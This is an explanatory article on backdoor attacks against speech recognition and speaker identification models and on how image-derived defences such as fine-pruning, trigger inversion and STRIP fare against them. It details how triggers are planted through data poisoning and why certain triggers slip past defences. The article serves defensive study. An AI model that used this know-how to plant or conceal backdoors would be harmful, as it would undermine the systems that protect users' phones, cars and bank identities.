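# Image backdoor defences applied to voice recognition: pruning, fine-tuning and trigger inversion

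## Backdoors in voice recognition and the defences built for images

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a signal chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where the trigger might be a sticker on a road sign, and designed most of the known defences for these classifiers. Voice recognition models, which recognise spoken commands, transcribe speech or identify speakers, have the same weakness. They are now used to unlock phones, carry out spoken commands in cars and confirm callers' identities to banks, and people trying to protect them have often borrowed defences designed for images.

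A voice recogniser might sort one-second recordings into ten commands: "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go". These words come from a public collection of 105,829 short recordings that Warden described in *Speech Commands* (2018) and that many experiments on voice backdoors use. An attacker could plant a backdoor in this recogniser whose trigger is a faint tone. When a user says "stop" in a quiet room, the recogniser outputs "stop", but while the tone is playing, it outputs "up" for "stop" and every other command.

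Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, built a backdoor triggered by a tone too high for people to hear, with "off" as the target word. Altering at most 80 training recordings, 0.59% of the ten-word training set, was enough for a strong attack when the tone was long. The backdoor had no visible effect on normal performance. The smaller of their two convolutional networks scored 90.13% on ordinary recordings without the backdoor and 90.14% with it. They also put a backdoored recogniser on an Android phone and manipulated its output by playing the tone nearby. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the original recordings' sampling rate was too low to hold such a high tone, so the researchers had to convert them first.

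### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker can start by poisoning the training data. In the running example, the attacker takes some recordings of other words, mixes in the tone, labels them "up" and gets them into the training set. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on every example, including the poisoned ones. The poisoned recordings all contain the tone and are all labelled "up", so the network learns the tone as a sign of "up", alongside the sound of the word itself.

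The way Speech Commands was collected shows how poisoned recordings could enter a voice dataset. Warden gathered most of the recordings through an open web page, where volunteers read out words without creating an account. One crowd worker then listened to each clip and typed the word, and Warden deleted the clips where the typed word and the label disagreed. Even a single check should catch a recording of "left" labelled "up", but it would probably miss a faint tone under a genuine "up". It also would not protect against someone who later alters the dataset and distributes the modified copy.

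Backdoor attacks are less effective when the attacker keeps the labels correct. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, tested two attacks on ten-command recognisers. When they could relabel recordings, both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned. The average success rates were 81% and 73%, with 9% poisoned, when they could poison only recordings that already carried the target label.

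A dishonest training service has more freedom. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced backdoor poisoning, describes a customer who sends a network design and training data to an outside company and receives the trained weights. The customer tests the model on examples held back from the company and accepts it if its accuracy meets an agreed threshold. The company must keep to the customer's design, but it may add poisoned examples, change the training settings or set weights by hand. The test does not reveal the backdoor because none of the held-back examples contains the trigger. In the paper's road-sign detector, the backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

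The same paper shows that a backdoor can survive when a user downloads a tampered model and adapts it to a new task. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored detector on American road signs and then retrained it to recognise Swedish ones. The retrained detector still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

Studies differ in how much control they give the attacker, which affects how much a successful defence can be trusted. Cai and colleagues let the attacker alter only the training data. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) gave the attacker full control of training because they reasoned that a defence should face a strong opponent. Such an attacker can design the backdoor to survive a particular defence, which would be much harder for someone who only contributes recordings.

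It is uncertain how likely voice backdoors are outside the laboratory, and almost all the evidence about them comes from researchers attacking their own models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training. The real cases it lists involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no voice system. In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) describe data poisoning in audio as underexplored, without standard benchmarks or threat models.

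### Measuring the backdoor and the damage

Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers:

- **Clean accuracy** = trigger-free test recordings that the model labels correctly ÷ all trigger-free test recordings.
- **Attack success rate** = triggered recordings that get the attacker's output ÷ all triggered recordings in the test.

Suppose the ten-command recogniser is tested on 1,000 recordings, 100 for each word. It labels 950 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. The tester then mixes the tone into the 900 recordings of words other than "up". The recogniser outputs "up" for 891 of them, so the attack success rate is 99%.

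Counting the 100 genuine recordings of "up" would inflate the attack success rate. A perfect recogniser with no backdoor would label all of them "up", with or without the tone, and so appear to have a success rate of 10%. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of speaker identification, excludes the target's own recordings for this reason. Koffas and colleagues calculated their figures on the entire test set.

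A defence should reduce attack success without reducing clean accuracy. The rows below use invented figures for the running example to show what can go wrong when attack success is the only measure.

| State of the recogniser | Correct, out of 1,000 clean recordings | Clean accuracy | "Up", out of 900 triggered recordings | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 950 | 95% | 891 | 99% |
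| Properly repaired | 940 | 94% | 9 | 1% |
| Reduced to guessing at random | 100 | 10% | 90 | 10% |
| Stuck on "stop" | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0% |

The recogniser stuck on "stop" has the best attack success rate of the four but is useless. A model reduced to guessing also stops responding to the trigger, because it no longer responds to any input. This happens at least in part in real experiments. When Cai and colleagues pruned a backdoored ten-command recogniser, attack success fell by almost the same amount as clean accuracy, so most of the apparent repair was damage to the recogniser.

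A defence can also make a model much less accurate on clean recordings while barely affecting the attack. Xiong and colleagues trained a backdoored model to tell 251 speakers apart, then removed all frequencies above 3.4 kHz from each recording before it reached the model. On one of their three networks, clean accuracy fell from 98.89% to 13.59%, while attack success fell only from 99.70% to 98.92%.

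A defender with some trustworthy recordings can measure clean accuracy at any time, but cannot measure attack success without the trigger, which only the attacker's circle has. Liu and colleagues point out that a defender pruning a model therefore cannot see when the backdoor stops working, and has to decide when to stop pruning by watching clean accuracy. Researchers can report attack success rates in published tests because they planted the backdoors themselves.

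### What voice models output

A command recogniser picks one label from a short, fixed list, just as an image classifier does. The standard Speech Commands test adds labels for unknown words and silence, but the recogniser still picks one label.

Speaker identification is also a classification task. The model chooses who is speaking from a fixed set of people, each of whom is a class. A backdoor makes the model identify anyone who speaks with the trigger present as one person chosen by the attacker.

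Transcription produces a sequence of words of no fixed length, so a single accuracy figure describes it poorly. Researchers use the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the kitchen light off" and the transcript reads "turn the chicken light", it has one substitution and one deletion in five words, an error rate of 40%. The output an attacker wants may be a whole phrase, so a tester has to decide whether a close but inexact match counts as a successful attack.

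Speaker verification checks whether two recordings come from the same person. Kamel and colleagues divide the process into three stages. During training, a network learns from many voices to turn a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents how a person sounds. During enrolment, a user records a few samples and the system stores the resulting embedding. During recognition, the system compares the embedding of a new recording with the stored one and accepts the speaker if the two are similar enough. An attack on speaker verification succeeds when the system accepts the wrong person.

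These differences limit which image defences can be borrowed. A method that examines each class of an image classifier in turn can do the same for ten commands or 251 speakers. Transcription has no such short list of classes, and a verification system may have to recognise people who enrolled long after training ended. Most of the published evidence doesn't cover these harder cases. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting triggered recordings, notes that classification is the dominant setting in research on audio backdoors. Results on command recognisers are therefore limited evidence about transcription and verification, even though all three are labelled "speech".

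### The defences and what they assume

Defenders have three families of methods, and the choice depends largely on what they can access. With the model's weights and a small set of clean recordings, they can repair the model by pruning, which switches off selected neurons, or by fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the clean recordings. For fine-tuning, Cai and colleagues used 10% of the clean training data and Xiong and colleagues 5%. With the same access, defenders can also use trigger inversion, the method Wang, Yao and colleagues used in *Neural Cleanse*. It searches for a small input change that sends everything to one class and treats that change as evidence of a backdoor. A defender who can only submit recordings and read the model's answers has to work on the inputs, either by cleaning each recording before it reaches the model or by checking whether the model responds oddly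 when the recording is disturbed. Some of these checks need more access, either to the activity of neurons inside the model or to a probability for every label, but the STEP detector needs only the final label and a few clean recordings for comparison.

Which of these methods a defender can use depends partly on how the backdoor got in. A company that trained its own model on poisoned data has the weights, but it cannot safely take clean recordings from the same collection without checking them. The customer of a training service has the weights and the held-back test recordings. Someone who rents a recogniser over the internet usually has only its outputs. NIST also describes screening the training data for poisoned examples, but the buyer of a finished model rarely has that data.

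Many image defences will run on a voice model with little modification. Voice recognition systems often start by converting the recording into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short time frame, and a network designed for pictures can process that grid. Liu and colleagues took this approach when they first tested pruning and fine-tuning. Alongside their face and road-sign models, they backdoored a spoken-digit recogniser built on AlexNet, a well-known image network. The trigger was a fixed noise pattern, which closely resembled a sticker on an image. Before any defence, the recogniser had a clean accuracy of 99% and an attack success rate of 77%.

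It is harder to say whether the defences work on voice models in general, because each one relies on an assumption about triggers. NIST cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless one assumes something about the attack. In the running example, a tone that always accompanies the label "up" predicts that label as well as the vowel in the word does, so the defender has to assume some way in which the tone differs from the vowel. Defenders have mostly based such assumptions on images, and according to NIST, most defences target image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern.

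Pruning assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons that are almost inactive on clean inputs. Fine-tuning assumes that a model will lose the backdoor after training for a while on only clean data. Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is a small change that is the same every time. Many run-time checks assume that a trigger still controls the output when the input is heavily disturbed.

There is reason to doubt that these assumptions hold for audio. Cai and colleagues found most image defences too specific to images for direct use on audio, and tested their attacks against three that were general enough. The STEP paper argues that methods expecting a localised patch, or a trigger independent of the input, do not cover the variety of audio triggers, though this claim also helps promote the paper's own competing method. In 2026, *SpeechGuard* still described a gap in defences for speech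 recognition.

But the trouble may come from the kind of trigger rather than from sound itself. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that existing inversion methods fail on images when the trigger is a change of style across the whole picture. For each defence, we therefore need to check whether its assumption about triggers holds for sound and, if it doesn't, whether the cause is sound itself or a kind of trigger that would also defeat the defence on images.

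## What changes when the input is sound

Converting a recording into a spectrogram lets image defences run on voice models but discards part of the sound. A trigger sound also mixes with whatever else the microphone picks up, while a trigger sticker in a photograph covers what is behind it.

### From waveform to network

A waveform is a list of air pressure measurements that a microphone takes thousands of times a second. Speech Commands recordings contain 16,000 measurements a second. A digital recording can only hold frequencies below half its sampling rate, in this case 8,000 hertz. Human hearing ends at around 20,000 hertz, so the inaudible tone that Koffas and colleagues used needs more than 40,000 measurements a second. A device that filters out high frequencies and then records at 16,000 measurements a second removes this trigger before any recognition software runs. Koffas and colleagues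 list this as a limitation of their attack, though they note that public transcription services also accept higher rates. Some ultrasonic attacks can still get through, because they exploit the nonlinear response of microphones, which can shift ultrasound into the range that the device records. *Speed Master*, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, cites one such attack.

The software next cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, because the frequencies in speech change from moment to moment. The frames are commonly 25 milliseconds long and start 10 milliseconds apart, which gives about 98 frames in a second. A Fourier transform then splits each frame into its component frequencies and gives the magnitude and phase of each. The magnitude is the frequency's strength, and the phase is the point its wave has reached in its cycle when the frame begins. A magnitude spectrogram keeps the magnitudes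 for each frame and drops the phases.

Many recognisers compress the spectrogram further into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The software adds up the energy in a few dozen frequency bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones to match human hearing. It then takes the logarithm of each band's energy and applies a cosine transform, which describes the shape of the resulting curve in a short list of numbers. With 40 bands, a one-second recording shrinks from 16,000 numbers to about 3,900 band energies before the cosine transform.

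The overlapping frames help explain why some short triggers work better than others. A 20-millisecond tone touches four or five frames. When Koffas and colleagues split the same 20 milliseconds into five pieces spread across the recording, the tone touched 10 to 15 frames and was substantially more effective on their smaller convolutional network. A defence that looks for one compact patch in the spectrogram is poorly suited to a trigger like this.

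Some models skip the fixed conversion to a spectrogram and take the waveform itself. *Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition* (2022) introduced one such model, RawNet3, which had an error rate below 1% on a standard speaker verification test. *MR-RawNet* (2024) describes RawNet3's first layer as a bank of filters that turns the waveform into a two-dimensional map, which later layers turn into a speaker embedding. The model learns these filters during training, so a defender cannot assume that the map keeps and discards the same information as an ordinary spectrogram.

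A defender can intervene at each stage:

- **Waveform:** filter the recording, resample it, reduce noise or cut out stretches without speech.
- **Features:** look for an odd line or patch in the spectrogram, or search by optimisation for a pattern that forces one output.
- **Network:** measure which neurons are active on clean speech, then prune or retrain.
- **Output:** disturb the recording and check whether the answer changes as much as it should.

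If a network receives only a spectrogram, a trigger must change the spectrogram to work. The change may still be too faint or too spread out for a person or a simple detector to find.

### How a sound differs from a patch

*Going In Style* (Koffas, Pajola and colleagues, 2022) points out that an image patch replaces the pixels beneath it, whereas a tone is added to the speech. If *x* is the waveform of a spoken word and *t* is the waveform of the tone, the recogniser receives *x* + *t*. The word is still there, which helps a defender who can separate the two sounds.

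Addition also makes the trigger's strength depend on how loudly the person speaks. In the phone experiment with the ultrasonic tone, Koffas and colleagues activated the backdoor in silence, but the tone was too weak to overcome speech. Home cinema speakers gave a success rate above 80% from up to a metre away, while a laptop had to be right next to the phone. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) used clicks as triggers and allowed for the loudness of the speech by varying the click's energy from about half to about twice that of the speech.

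When a trigger tone is added to speech, the waveforms add exactly but the spectrograms do not. At frequencies the speech and tone share, they may reinforce or partly cancel each other, depending on their phases. The logarithm in the MFCC calculation also reduces the tone's effect wherever the speech is already strong. The same tone therefore affects different recordings somewhat differently, and a search for one fixed pattern in the spectrogram can only approximate it.

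Volume normalisation can defeat at least one image defence, SCALE-UP. This defence multiplies an input by several factors and treats it as suspicious if the label stays unusually stable, on the theory that multiplication strengthens the trigger. When Wang and colleagues tested SCALE-UP alongside their STEP detector, it did no better than chance on a speaker identification model, because the model first adjusted every recording to a standard volume, which cancelled the multiplication. SCALE-UP worked well on a verification model that lacked this step, so the failure came from routine preprocessing rather than a general property of sound.

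A trigger can also occur at any moment. An attacker often cannot control when a device starts recording, or how a developer will split long recordings for training. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026), which plants backdoors in pre-trained models, therefore requires a trigger to work at any offset in any recording, and inserts the sound at random starting points during training. Timing still matters for very short tones. On the smaller network in the ultrasonic study, the tone worked worst in the middle of the recording because it overlapped with the word there.

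Defences that look in one place have difficulty detecting moving triggers. NEO, another image defence, hides small regions of an input and checks whether the label changes. Wang and colleagues adapted it to hide 100-millisecond stretches of sound, and it performed at chance level. They attribute this to triggers that run through the whole recording, which no single stretch can contain. But NEO did equally badly on two triggers they describe as localised, a sine tone and a clip of natural sound, so there must be a further cause.

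Attackers who upload an audio file can deliver a trigger exactly. If they play it in a room, the loudspeaker weakens some frequencies, the walls add echoes and the microphone adds noise. Ye and colleagues prepared their *Speed Master* backdoor for this by adding simulated echoes and noise during training. When they played 100 recordings with altered tempo in a conference room, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on two speaker-recognition models. Wang and colleagues played three kinds of trigger to three phones. On spoken commands, the sine tone's success rate fell to 90%, while a natural sound's stayed at 100%.

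A trigger that still works after being played and recorded in a room may also survive the mild filtering or noise that a defender adds. Many published triggers were not tested this way because researchers mixed them in digitally, so they may be easier to disrupt than you would expect from their success rates.

The output of a voice model can also cause difficulties. STEP checks whether a disturbed recording gets a different label, but two transcripts of the same recording may differ by a single word. Wang and colleagues suggest that a version for transcription would have to measure how similar the two transcripts are. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, built backdoors that insert or remove "not" in whatever the target person says. A defender can't search for a single malicious transcript because the attacker's output varies with each sentence. The attack by Yun and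 colleagues has no target output, since they aim only to make the model's internal representation useless.

### Additive, transformation and meaningful triggers

Defenders can most usefully sort audio triggers by what would have to change to remove them. A trigger can be a separate sound, an operation on the recording, or an ordinary feature of human speech.

**Additive triggers** are fixed sounds mixed into the recording, so the triggered version of *x* is *x* + *t*. Examples include the ultrasonic tone and ambient sounds such as birdsong, footsteps or a siren, which help the attacker because they don't seem out of place. Because *t* is separate from the speech, a defender can try to detect it or filter it out. Krčo and colleagues describe an attack on the transcription model Whisper that used environmental sounds. Voice activity detection, which finds the parts of a recording that contain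 speech, mitigated the attack. This defence should be less effective when the sound plays during speech.

A **transformation trigger** is an operation *S*, such as raising the pitch or changing the speed, applied to a whole recording *x* to produce the triggered version *S*(*x*). The resulting change differs from one recording to the next. In *Going In Style*, Koffas, Pajola and colleagues describe the trigger as moving from something a sample "has" to something it "is". Their attack, JingleBack, used six combinations of electric guitar effects and succeeded up to 96% of the time.

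Some of the guitar effects noticeably distorted the speech. Listeners identified 95% of the words correctly in unaltered recordings, but between 45% and 89% after the various effects. Two of the effects also made models without a backdoor misrecognise about 70% of recordings. So a defender cannot conclude that a model has a backdoor just because it mislabels a distorted recording.

Cai and colleagues combined both kinds in an attack called PBSM. It raises the pitch of the recording and hides a short, high-pitched sound at the loudest point, where people are least likely to notice it. A filter may remove the short sound, but the speech stays at the raised pitch. The loudest point also differs between recordings, so a defender can't find the sound by looking for a clip that recurs in the same place.

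Voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, is also a transformation. Cai and colleagues used it in their second attack, VSVC. *Fake the Real*, by Ye, Mao and colleagues, used it against two command recognisers and two speaker recognisers, and succeeded more than 99% of the time on all four. The model had apparently learned traces of the conversion as its trigger rather than the imitated voice. Genuine recordings of the imitated people never activated the backdoor, while converted speech based on other sentences from the same person did so at least 92% of the time.

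Speed changes sound even less artificial, since people naturally speak faster or slower. *Speed Master* has one version that also shifts the pitch, as when a tape plays at the wrong speed, and another that keeps the pitch constant. Both succeeded at least 98.7% of the time on two speaker models and two datasets.

None of these operations leaves a fixed sound that a defender could subtract, and they may also defeat checks that rely on the trigger being dominant. STRIP, for example, mixes the input with other recordings and looks for predictions that stay unusually stable. The added recordings have not gone through the transformation, so mixing them in dilutes its effect. In tests by Wang and colleagues, STRIP detected tone triggers almost perfectly but did much worse against a trigger based on a room's echoes.

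**Meaningful triggers** are features of speech that tell listeners how something is said or who is saying it. *EmoBack* (2024) uses emotion. The attacker takes recordings that a dataset already labels with an emotion, such as anger, and changes the speaker label on some of them to the target person. The model then learns to identify angry speech as the target person. Because the anger in the training data is real, the recordings contain no added sound or trace of processing.

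Krčo and colleagues made a person's own voice the trigger. They fine-tuned transcription models to replace everything the actor Judi Dench said with a fixed phrase, while transcribing everyone else normally. On real recordings from held-out sessions, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time in Whisper-medium and 97.0% in Parakeet, with false-positive rates of 1.7% and 0% on other celebrities' speech. The attacker needs no access to the recording because the victim sets off the backdoor by speaking, and the words spoken contain no sign of it. A filter that removed this trigger would have to remove what makes the voice recognisable.

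The boundaries are not sharp. Using software to make neutral speech sound angry would be a transformation, but so are a room's echoes, which occur without any software. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) instead divides triggers into perturbation triggers, which mostly imitate image attacks, and component triggers, which alter elements of speech such as pitch, timbre and prosody. That grouping describes how attackers build triggers, but it is less helpful to a defender, because a pitch change made by software may leave detectable traces and a naturally angry voice will not.

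### GDBACK: a trigger in the phase

GDBACK, the attack that Xiong and colleagues designed, is a particularly clean example of a transformation trigger. The attacker passes selected training recordings through the same all-pass filter and labels them as the target speaker. An all-pass filter lets every frequency through at its original strength but delays some frequencies more than others. If *X* is the original sound and *Y* the filtered one, then at each frequency *f*:

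- magnitude of *Y*(*f*) = magnitude of *X*(*f*)
- phase of *Y*(*f*) = phase of *X*(*f*) + the filter's phase shift at *f*

GDBACK applies the same phase shift to every recording, but each recording starts with a different phase, so the result is different each time. Two earlier attacks, PhaseBack and StealthPhase, instead overwrite part of each recording's phase with a fixed pattern, which is closer to putting a patch on an image. The name GDBACK refers to group delay, the delay that a filter causes at each frequency. Group delay is the negative of the rate at which the phase shift changes with frequency.

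Xiong and colleagues tested the attack on speaker identification, with 251 speakers from each of two collections. LibriSpeech contains recordings of people reading audiobooks, and VoxCeleb1 contains interviews and other media recordings made in more varied conditions. They trained x-vector, ECAPA-TDNN and RawNet3 models on each collection. The first two use spectral features. Attack success ranged from 94.66% to 99.70% across the six combinations of model and collection, with a mean of 97.00%. The backdoor changed clean accuracy by at most 1.54 percentage points.

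In the same tests, PhaseBack averaged 90.58% and StealthPhase 76.09%. PBSM was stronger than GDBACK, reaching at least 99.84% in every combination, but it badly degraded the speech. An automatic quality predictor gave PBSM recordings an average of 1.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.08 for clean speech and 4.03 for GDBACK. Whisper transcribed GDBACK recordings almost as well as clean ones, with a word error rate of 6.73% compared with 6.48%.

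To find out what the backdoor responds to, Xiong and colleagues gave a backdoored ECAPA-TDNN different parts of the triggered signal. They used 1,000 recordings of people other than the target.

| What the model received | Identified as the target speaker |
|---|---|
| Clean recording | 0.20% |
| Only the filter's effect on phase | 99.80% |
| Only the filter's effect on magnitude | 0.30% |
| Triggered recording with the phase change reversed | 0.10% |

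The phase change is therefore enough to activate the backdoor, and the magnitude change has almost no effect. ECAPA-TDNN uses spectral features, which mostly leave out phase, but it can probably still detect the phase change because the recording is divided into frames. An all-pass filter preserves the magnitudes of the recording as a whole, but delaying a frequency moves some of its energy from one frame into the next. This slightly changes the magnitudes within individual frames, always around the same frequencies, and the network can learn this pattern.

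On this account, the trigger changes the spectrogram only very slightly. Xiong and colleagues found that the spectrograms of clean and triggered speech look similar, and they warn that defences that concentrate on magnitude may miss the trigger. The phase experiment covered only ECAPA-TDNN, so the other two models may detect the trigger differently.

The backdoor responds to a narrow range of filters. When Xiong and colleagues shifted the filter's frequency by one eighth in either direction, attack success fell from 98.70% to 1.50% or less. Someone who knew the filter could reverse it, as the last row of the table shows, but a defender is unlikely to guess it.

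The trigger also worked when played aloud. Xiong and colleagues played 200 triggered recordings for each model from a smartphone and recorded them on a computer a metre away. Attack success was 96.50% on ECAPA-TDNN and 99.00% on x-vector, but on RawNet3 it fell from 96.00% to 78.00%. Strong simulated echoes reduced ECAPA-TDNN's clean accuracy from 98.9% to 40.2%, but reduced attack success only to 82.0%. In the same study, the backdoor largely withstood pruning, fine-tuning, trigger inversion and input filtering.

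### Where each defence's assumption may fail

The table lists reasons why a defence might fail on sound. Whether it actually fails depends on the trigger and the model.

| Defence | Assumption | Audio property that may break it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or resampling recordings | The trigger uses frequencies that speech does not need | Changes of pitch, speed and phase affect the same frequencies as speech |
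| Cutting out stretches without speech | The trigger is a separate, non-speech sound | The trigger may play under the words or be part of the voice |
| Pruning | The backdoor depends on neurons that are almost inactive on clean data | Neurons that process ordinary pitch, timing or voice may also process the trigger |
| Clean fine-tuning | The model loses the backdoor when it trains on clean data alone | Features that carry the trigger may also help to recognise clean speech, so training may preserve them |
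| Trigger inversion | One small, fixed change sends every input to one class | A transformation alters the whole recording, differently each time, and transcription has no short list of classes |
| Mixing in other recordings (STRIP) | The trigger still controls the output | Ordinary speech dilutes a transformation |
| Multiplying the input (SCALE-UP) | Multiplication strengthens the trigger | Many models adjust every recording to a standard volume |
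| Hiding one region at a time (NEO) | The trigger occupies a small region | A trigger may run through the whole recording or occur in scattered pieces |

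## Pruning neurons that clean speech does not use

Pruning relies on the idea that a backdoor depends on neurons the model hardly uses for anything else. A defender who finds these neurons can switch them off and keep the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues tried this on speech in 2018, and it worked well. In most later tests on voice models, the recogniser stopped working at the same time as the backdoor or before it, though the use of audio is only one possible reason.

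### How fine-pruning works

Each neuron in the networks that Liu and colleagues studied computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias. It outputs the result if that is positive, and zero if not:

output = max(0, weights × inputs + bias)

A neuron is active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is zero. A convolutional network slides small filters across the spectrogram, and all the outputs of one filter make up a channel. Defenders prune these networks a whole channel at a time, though papers call this pruning a neuron.

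Fine-pruning has five steps:

1. Run clean recordings through the suspect model.
2. Average each neuron's output over all the recordings.
3. Switch off the neuron with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
4. Continue with the next lowest until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount.
5. Train the remaining network on clean recordings.

The first four steps are pruning, which takes little compute because the defender only has to run the model. The last step is fine-tuning on clean data, which took Liu and colleagues less than an hour on AlexNet, whereas training that network from scratch can take more than six days. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, where removing a neuron has the largest effect on the output, and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

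They expected backdoors among the least active neurons because a network usually has more neurons than its task needs, and Gu and colleagues had found that triggered images activated some neurons that stayed dormant on clean ones. Training on poisoned data seemed to have made spare neurons respond to the trigger. The invented figures below illustrate this for the ten-command recogniser whose trigger is a faint tone.

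| Neuron | Average output on clean speech | Average output with the tone | What happens when the defender removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | Nothing |
| B | 0.0 | 2.1 | Attack success falls |
| C | 0.1 | 1.8 | Attack success falls |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | Clean accuracy falls |
| E | 1.6 | 1.5 | Clean accuracy falls |

Liu and colleagues observed three phases when they pruned in this order. First they removed neurons like A, which neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, and nothing changed. Then they reached neurons like B and C, and attack success fell while clean accuracy held. Finally only neurons like D and E were left, and clean accuracy began to fall. In their three models, attack success dropped sharply only after they removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

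The defender has no triggered recordings and so cannot fill in the tone column of this table. Instead, the defender stops pruning when clean accuracy falls. If every backdoor neuron has a low average activation on clean speech, they will all have been removed by then. But if neuron B averaged 1.2 on clean speech, the defender would reach it only after D, when the recogniser was already getting worse. Pruning therefore requires backdoor neurons to be nearly dormant on clean speech, not just more active on the trigger.

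### The 2018 speech test

The speech model in the original study was the spoken-digit recogniser built on AlexNet. Liu and colleagues trained it on 3,000 clean recordings, 300 per digit, and added 300 with the noise trigger. The noise raised the recognised digit by one, so a triggered "three" came out as "four" and a triggered "nine" as "zero". They tested the model on 1,684 other recordings.

They built a second backdoor to survive pruning. An attacker who controls training can make the backdoor share neurons with the normal task and leave the other neurons as decoys. The decoys are dormant on clean speech, so the defender removes them first and the backdoor is unaffected. In the speech model, this attack confined the normal task and the backdoor to about 15% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer.

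| Defence | Ordinary backdoor: attack success | Clean accuracy | Backdoor built to survive pruning: attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99.0% | 78% | 98.8% |
| Pruning alone | 13% | 4% lower | 13% | 55% lower |
| Fine-tuning alone | 43.5% | 99.0% | 52% | 98.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 2% | 98.8% | 0% | 98.6% |

Fine-tuning alone left the ordinary backdoor more than half as strong as before. Liu and colleagues explain that training changes a weight according to how much the change would reduce the error on the current example. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean recording does not affect those errors, so its weights stay the same. Pruning removes these neurons, and fine-tuning can then adjust the ones that remain.

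The same reasoning suggests that fine-tuning alone should remove the backdoor built to survive pruning, because clean speech activates the neurons it uses. That happened in the face recognition model, where fine-tuning reduced attack success from 99.8% to zero. In the speech model, fine-tuning left attack success at 52%, and only fine-pruning reduced it to zero. Removing dormant decoy neurons should not affect the output, so something else must have helped. Pruning may also have removed some of the neurons that the backdoor shares with clean speech, which would have weakened the backdoor before fine-tuning began.

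Liu and colleagues found dormant backdoor neurons in the speech model as well as in the face model, so the assumption can hold for speech. But the test conditions were favourable. The trigger was a single fixed noise, and AlexNet was designed to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so it probably had plenty of spare capacity for recognising ten digits. The attack was also fairly weak even without a defence. All the networks in the study were convolutional, and the researchers said they could not be sure that the defence would work on other kinds, such as the recurrent networks often used for sequences. They also could not rule out that an attacker might prepare the weights so that fine-tuning settles on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor.

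### Fine-pruning on newer command recognisers

Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) ran the most extensive later test of fine-pruning, on five networks and seven triggers, in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*. They poisoned 10% of the training data, made "up" the target word and gave the defender 5% of the clean training data. Of the five networks, ResNet and the small CNN are convolutional. LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads the recording frame by frame and carries information forward. KWT is a transformer, and EAT combines convolutional and transformer layers and takes the waveform directly as input. The table gives averages for ten commands.

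| Network | Triggers tested | Attack success before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5 | 91.72% → 25.04% | 94.54% → 31.62% |
| LSTM | 5 | 94.85% → 79.57% | 94.78% → 70.85% |
| Small CNN | 3 | 99.62% → 65.03% | 90.58% → 63.24% |
| KWT | 2 | 96.02% → 20.18% | 91.32% → 71.51% |
| EAT | 2 | 99.54% → 0.00% | 95.48% → 10.03% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-pruning "fails completely in the audio domain". None of these recognisers would be usable afterwards, but the reasons seem to differ between networks.

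For EAT, clean accuracy fell to chance and the network never output "up" for a triggered recording, so it was probably stuck on one or a few wrong words. We therefore can't tell from its attack success of zero whether pruning removed the neurons responsible for the backdoor.

ResNet lost 63 percentage points of clean accuracy. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the defender would have stopped pruning after losing about four points, and fine-tuning should then have recovered some of them. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have caused the damage, because when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same network without pruning it, clean accuracy stayed above 90% on all three triggers they tried. For the pruned network, they don't report how many neurons they removed or when they stopped. If even light pruning had damaged ResNet this badly, a defender following Liu and colleagues' rule would have ended up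 with a working recogniser that still had its backdoor. That would also be a failure, but not the loss of clean accuracy shown in the table.

Over-pruning can also make a backdoor look stronger. FlowMur is an attack that uses a neural network to generate its trigger. On ResNet, its success rate rose from 62.59% to 86.23% after fine-pruning, while clean accuracy fell to 29.63%. A damaged recogniser that outputs the target word, "up", for most recordings, with or without the trigger, would produce figures like these.

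The effect of fine-pruning also seems to depend on the network's architecture. After fine-pruning, the ultrasonic tone still worked 97.21% of the time on LSTM, even though clean accuracy had fallen to 51.42%. On ResNet it worked only 7.81% of the time, with clean accuracy at 28.71%. One possible reason is that an LSTM has no equivalent of a dormant ReLU neuron. Its units output both positive and negative values, so a unit that is strongly active in both directions can have an average near zero. A defender who ranks units by that average could remove useful ones and keep the backdoor. However, the two results may not be directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues may have pruned the networks by different amounts.

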